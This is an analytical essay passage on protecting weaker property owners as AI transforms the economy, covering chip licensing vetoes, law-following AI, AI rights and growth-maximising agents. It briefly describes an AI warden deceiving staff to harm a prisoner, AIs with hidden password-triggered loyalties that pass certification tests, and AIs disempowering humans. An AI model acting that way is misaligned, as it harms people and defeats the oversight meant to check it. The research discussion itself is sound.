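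### How the British aristocracy lost its position

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that owning capital will not keep people in charge of an economy that AI has transformed. He compares capital owners to landed aristocrats, who lost their position as industry grew even though the law still protected their property.

British landowners lost income in the late nineteenth century even though nobody took their land. A government survey in the 1870s found that about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the United Kingdom's land. Landowners also dominated Parliament. Then steamships brought cheap American grain, and the price of wheat fell by about half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s. Rents fell too, while fortunes from industry and finance kept growing.

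Parliament used the law against Britain's landed aristocrats. It introduced an estate duty in 1894 with a top rate of 8%, which rose to 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949. When the House of Lords, where the aristocrats sat, rejected a budget with new taxes on land in 1909, the government fought two elections over the issue and then removed the Lords' power to block such laws. In Ireland, the state lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords, who received a bonus for selling. By the early 1920s, more than half of Ireland's land had changed hands this way.

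Millidge's premise is only half right, because courts continued to protect titles but voters and their representatives rewrote the taxes and the terms on which landlords could hold their estates. If an owner dies every 30 years, a duty of 40% leaves only 22% of an estate after three deaths, unless the estate grows in between. The estate has to grow by about 1.7% a year to stay the same size, or by about 5.5% if the duty is 80%, which is more than the human-centred owner achieves in the earlier example. In practice, many families avoided the duty by giving property to heirs well before the owner died.

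Historians disagree about how much land the aristocrats sold. F. M. L. Thompson suggested in *English Landed Society in the Nineteenth Century* (1963) that about a quarter of England changed hands between 1918 and 1921. John Beckett and Michael Turner later re-examined the evidence and concluded that the figure was much lower. Some families did very well by keeping the right land. The Grosvenors acquired fields west of London by marriage in 1677, the city grew over them, and the family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia. Because the family collected rent from industrialists and bankers, it did not need to go into industry itself.

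Family wealth also lasted longer than political power. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015) used rare surnames and records of what people left at death to follow the wealth of 18,869 people over five generations. They estimated that each generation passed on about 70–75% of its advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a family a hundred times as rich as a typical one would still be three to four times as rich in the fifth generation. The rise of estate duty and the other upheavals of the period changed this rate surprisingly little. The sample includes rich families of every kind, so it does not measure the aristocracy alone, but the results make it hard to believe that most old fortunes vanished.

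Millidge is therefore right about the aristocrats' position, but many of their families kept a good deal of property. One reason is that they could copy the people who were overtaking them, and many sold land to buy railway shares and foreign bonds. They also had plenty of time. If the rest of the economy grows 2% a year faster than an owner's income, it takes a century to grow sevenfold relative to that income. If the economy grows 30% a year and her income grows 5%, it takes about nine years, and a human-centred owner might have to find new investments and political allies in that time.

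## Arrangements meant to protect weaker owners

A human-centred owner would be safer with some protection in place before she falls far behind the rest of the economy. Most existing proposals come from people worried about war between countries or about AIs with hostile goals, so they need adapting to protect a farmer from a very rich neighbour. Nearly all need somebody to enforce them, and most stop working once the stronger party is far enough ahead.

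### Chips that run only under agreed conditions

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. Opening the case would erase the chip's secret keys and could blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. The second processor could prove facts about how the owner uses the chip, such as how much computing went into training a model, without revealing the model. It could also block particular uses or require an operating licence.

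1. A licensing authority signs a digital permit that lets a chip run until a set date.
2. The second processor checks the signature and keeps track of the date with its own clock.
3. If no new permit arrives in time, the chip stops, or falls back to a short list of harmless uses.

An owner could block a simple "stop" command because he controls what reaches the chip. Permits that expire avoid this problem, but the authority has to wait for the last one to run out. If an owner's strength grows tenfold in a year, as in the extreme case considered earlier, he becomes about 1.8 times as strong during a three-month permit and 1.2 times as strong during a one-month permit.

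*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how licences for chips could give each bloc of countries a veto over the others' AI. Suppose there are three blocs. If a licence needs all three signatures, any bloc can shut down much of the others' computing power by refusing to sign. If it needs two, any two blocs can shut down the third. If it needs only one, each bloc can license its own chips and no bloc has a veto.

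Aarne and Petrie don't expect blocs to use the veto regularly. A bloc falling behind could threaten to use it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. This would ease the commitment problem, because the weaker side would keep some power over the stronger one even after falling behind militarily.

The veto fails if one bloc can secretly run chips without a licence. That bloc could refuse to sign everyone else's licences and be the only one left with working AI. To prevent this, inspectors from rival blocs would watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised chip from a batch of 1,000, but only about a 10% chance if the batch were 100.

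Aarne and Petrie also model whether two blocs would keep to an agreement on AI. Each bloc values the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at *W*, and losing it at 0. With probability *d*, a race ends in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0 to both. If there is no catastrophe, a bloc that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Each bloc therefore keeps to the agreement as long as *W*(1 − *d*)*q* is less than 1. With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, the agreement holds if *q* is below about 74%.

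A growth-maximising bloc would be harder to satisfy. If the agreement gives it half of everything and it values having everything twice as highly, then *W* = 2 and it breaks the agreement once its chance of winning, *q*, is above 56%. If the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths, the agreement fails when one side is 1.25 times as strong as the other, compared with about 2.9 times when *W* = 1.5. If two sides started equal and grew at 30% and 5% a year, the gap would reach 1.25 times after about one year and 2.9 times after about five.

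Some of the paper's other guarantees are weaker still. Countries could agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size, but Aarne and Petrie concede that this could stop being enough if technology and economic strength diverge greatly. A leader could also promise not to develop weapons that would undermine others' nuclear deterrents, but by the time somebody invented a weapon the promise had not foreseen, the other countries would be at a massive disadvantage. They might therefore do better to demand a share of control early, while they still have leverage. The veto has a similar weakness, because a leader can leave the arrangement if it can make its own unrestricted chips and is strong enough to ignore the consequences.

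The main drawback for an individual owner is that governments would hold the vetoes, which might protect her country from a foreign rival but not her farm from her own government. If she owns chips, she would also lose some control over them, because somebody else could switch them off. Petrie and colleagues suggest always allowing small clusters of chips to run, as a kind of bill of rights, though they think this would be technically very hard. She would gain some protection against theft, since a thief could not renew the licences.

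### AI that refuses unlawful orders

An AI built to follow the law could protect an owner from her own government. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principals when they expect to get away with it, with law-following AIs, which are loyal only within the law. A law-following AI would refuse an order to clear a family off its land without legal authority. Such refusals would restore some of the protection that reluctant commanders gave the Russian parliament in 1991.

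An AI lacks some of the reasons human officials have to obey the law, such as fear of prison. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an AI prison warden that tricks the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner could have sued a human warden, but the relevant American law allows suits only against a "person", and the state may be immune. An owner might have similar trouble getting damages for what an AI official did to her house. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), few participants disputed that liability would deter government AIs less than human officials.

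*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before a government gives AIs any power, somebody should verify that the AIs will obey the law even when told not to. The longer article suggests a minimum test score, digital IDs that show which AIs have passed, and chips that run only certified AIs. The certifier could be a private or a government body. A government that certifies its own police robots has a conflict of interest, so a weak owner would want courts or opposition parties to be able to run the tests too.

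Even honest testing can miss an AI that would obey unlawful orders. An AI that obeyed one in 333 would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 1,000 unlawful orders in a test. An AI with a secret loyalty that only a password activates would probably pass a test of any length.

O'Keefe's earlier post *Law-Following AI 3* applies the idea to agreements between AI developers. Each developer would let a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, check its AIs, and would instruct those AIs to treat the agreement as binding. He accepts that this would probably not be watertight.

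A more basic problem is that a law-following AI helps carry out bad laws. It would enforce a power company's easement, an 80% estate duty, or any law that let companies take "idle" land. One reader of O'Keefe's post objected that such an AI would have handed Jews over to the Nazis in the 1940s because the law required it.

Laws written for people may also fail to cover what AIs can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that actions harmless when humans take them may do harm at the speed and scale of AI. For example, buying a farmer's debt is lawful, but an AI that bought every farm debt in a county could enable its owner to foreclose on half the farms.

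O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about requiring AI used in government to follow the law. They are unsure how far to extend the requirement to private owners, because strict approval rules could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. The requirement also does little to restrain an owner rich enough to train his own AI and run it on his own chips, unless the state can still inspect the AI and the chips.

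### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They have in mind AIs whose goals conflict with human goals. Under present law, each side's best strategy may be to destroy or permanently disempower the other. A peace contract would not fix this, because the victim of a breach would be unable to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small trades, which would make peace more valuable.

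Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking is then better whatever the other side does. If enforceable contracts raise the value of peace to 5, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. War is still possible, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too.

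These rights do much less to keep the peace if every AI obeys its owner. Contracts add value in the example because the AI could not trade before. Human owners can already trade and own things, so letting his AI do the same gives a growth-maximising owner no more reason to stay peaceful. In practice, whatever his AI owned would be his. He might use a million AI "persons" the way people now use shell companies, for example to get around a legal limit on how much land one person may own.

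The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also wants AIs to have a stake in the legal order, and his reasoning applies better to human owners. He points out that Americans with six-figure incomes pay about a fifth of their income to support the old, mainly because the alternatives, such as emigrating or becoming outlaws, are worse. At a tax rate of 99%, they might well leave. He expects AI companies that lease factories and buy power from humans to outgrow any that try to build a separate civilisation.

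A growth-maximising owner could reason the same way. If leaving the legal order would cost him a third of his income, he should put up with taxes and other people's property rights as long as they cost him less than that. If his robots can build everything he needs and leaving would cost him only 2%, he will put up with very little. Patel also warns that if democracies make AI too hard to use, the fastest growth may happen in a country with few controls and little redistribution. Human-centred owners elsewhere would then have much less leverage over it.

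### Restraining owners who want growth for its own sake

Carlsmith worries most about parties that value growth in itself. Two ordinary rivals might waste resources racing to settle the universe, but both would prefer an agreement to slow down. Even a rival that wanted only paperclips would agree, because it needs the resources to make paperclips. A party that values growth in itself would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. It has no other use for the galaxy's resources, so nobody can offer it a better one.

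Some bargains may still be possible. Suppose a growth-maximising owner has a 60% chance of winning a war over 100 sites, and the war would destroy a fifth of them. Fighting would leave him with 48 sites on average, so he should accept a settlement that gives him 50. But he would use those 50 to grow as fast as possible, and might return with a larger army. He has no reason to agree to stop growing permanently.

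Carlsmith therefore thinks others would have to restrain such parties. They could ban the creation of agents with these values, and enforce limits on space settlement, reproduction, economic growth, new technology and military build-up. The ban would do little about human owners who already want growth above all, so the limits on expansion and arms matter more for them.

He finds all this frightening because a body powerful enough to impose the limits could become totalitarian. It could also be incompetent, or could end exploration and discovery by keeping out newcomers, as guilds and monopolies do. He compares it to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A human-centred owner also has reason to worry about her own property, because an authority that can stop the richest man in the world from building on his land is strong enough to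 take hers.

Carlsmith also isn't sure that such restraint is possible. The enforcers would need great foresight and would have to prevent the same competition among themselves. People who seek power as a means may come to want it for its own sake, and this may help them compete. He thinks a world of growth-seekers could be very bad, though not necessarily worthless, since they would have to be intelligent and might be conscious. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on growth-seekers.

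The restraint also has to come early. If growth-maximising owners start with 10% of all wealth, and their wealth grows at 30% a year while everyone else's grows at 5%, they will own half of the total after about ten years. If they start with 1%, this takes between 21 and 22 years.

### Joint defence by a majority

While human-centred owners still have most of the wealth, they can defend one another. In the earlier contest over a power station worth *V*, the two sides had equal weapons and the holder could raise only 1% of *V*. Several such owners could each promise to put that 1% towards defending any of them who is attacked.

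| Owners in the pact | Defence available | Attacker's best spending | Chance of keeping the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01*V* | 0.09*V* | 10% |
| 25 | 0.25*V* | 0.25*V* | 50% |
| 100 | *V* | Nothing | 100% |

The pact of 100 is cheap and deters the attacker completely, as long as he can attack only one station at a time and the defenders can reach it quickly. If he has 9*V* to spend, he can fight for all 100 stations at once. The members then have a 10% chance of winning, the same as a single owner had alone.

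Joint defence has sometimes worked well. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. A United Nations commission then awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, which was paid from Iraq's oil revenue. But the coalition was far stronger than Iraq, and many of its members had their own reasons to keep Kuwait's oil out of Iraqi hands.

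In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but did not go to war for Ukraine. *Law-Following AI 3* cites the case as a reason for other countries to doubt such assurances.

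A defence pact among owners would face the same doubts. Each member would prefer to leave the defence to the others, and some might do better by joining the attacker, as in the coalition model. Members could program their defence robots to help one another automatically. This would make their promise to defend each other more believable, but it could also turn a small dispute into a large war.

### Dividing space before anyone takes it

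Nobody owns the resources of the solar system beyond Earth, so countries could divide them without taking anything from an existing owner. *Law-Following AI 3* lists space settlement among the subjects on which early agreements would be useful. If two countries had an equal chance of gaining a lead that would let the leader take everything, both would probably prefer a guaranteed half. Once one of them has the lead, it no longer has this reason to share.

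The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, bars countries from appropriating outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also makes them responsible for what their companies do there, and most lawyers conclude that a company can't own part of the Moon either. Gregory Nemitz, an American, claimed to own the asteroid Eros and billed NASA $20 for parking a spacecraft on it, but a federal court dismissed his case.

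The treaty does much less to stop one party from using everything. Whoever launches an object into space keeps ownership of it. A company that surrounded the sun with solar panels would own the panels, and they would block the sunlight from everyone else even though the company had no title to it. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they extract from asteroids, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Under the 1979 Moon Agreement, the Moon's resources are the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

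The Outer Space Treaty has no court or police force of its own, and a country can leave with a year's notice. A leading country that wanted most of the solar system could follow the rules until it was ready to expand and then withdraw, or it could argue that use is not the appropriation the treaty bans.

A better model may be the rules for satellites that stay above one point on the equator. In 1988 countries agreed on a plan that reserves an orbital position and some radio frequencies for each of them, including those with no satellites. A similar plan for the solar system could reserve sites for latecomers. If territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, an owner who reaches her share first can probably hold it, but if she leaves it empty, she has to rely on others to honour the agreement. She would be safer if the agreement let everyone send their own machines at the same time.

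### What a single owner can do

An owner can take some precautions without anyone else's agreement, such as holding a stake in whatever is growing fastest. If the human-centred owner in the earlier example had put a tenth of her money into firms that grew at 30% a year and left it there, she would have had about 10% of the combined fortunes after 20 years instead of 1.4%.

A weaker owner who buys shares would have to choose the right firms. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder found that about 4% of listed American companies accounted for the stock market's entire net gain over Treasury bills between 1926 and 2016. With a fund that holds the whole market, she wouldn't have to guess, but the fund may miss companies that stay private while they grow fastest.

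A farmer who owns shares in a company depends on courts that can control its managers. If the managers issued themselves enough new shares to cut her percentage stake by 5% a year, she would have only about 36% of her original stake after 20 years. Even if the shares do well, they only make up for lost wealth. They don't stop anyone from taking her farm, although she could spend the money on lawyers or guards.

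She could also spread her assets across several countries. If she has ten holdings, each with an independent 1% yearly risk of expropriation, the chance of losing all of them within a century is about 1%, compared with 63% for a single holding. But if half of that risk comes from events that would take all ten at once, such as one owner gaining a decisive advantage over every country, her chance of losing everything is at least 39%.

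Foreign property has its own risks, because governments often treat foreign owners worse than citizens, particularly in wartime. During the First World War, the United States seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer, and in 1918 it auctioned the business and the aspirin trademark for $5.3 million. An owner also can't spread the land she wants to live on across several countries.

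Finally, she could give somebody powerful a reason to protect her, for example by leasing part of her land to the local power company. She gives up some use of the land, and the lease protects her only while the company needs the site and has influence, a limit that the Mexican landlords' deals with generals also had.
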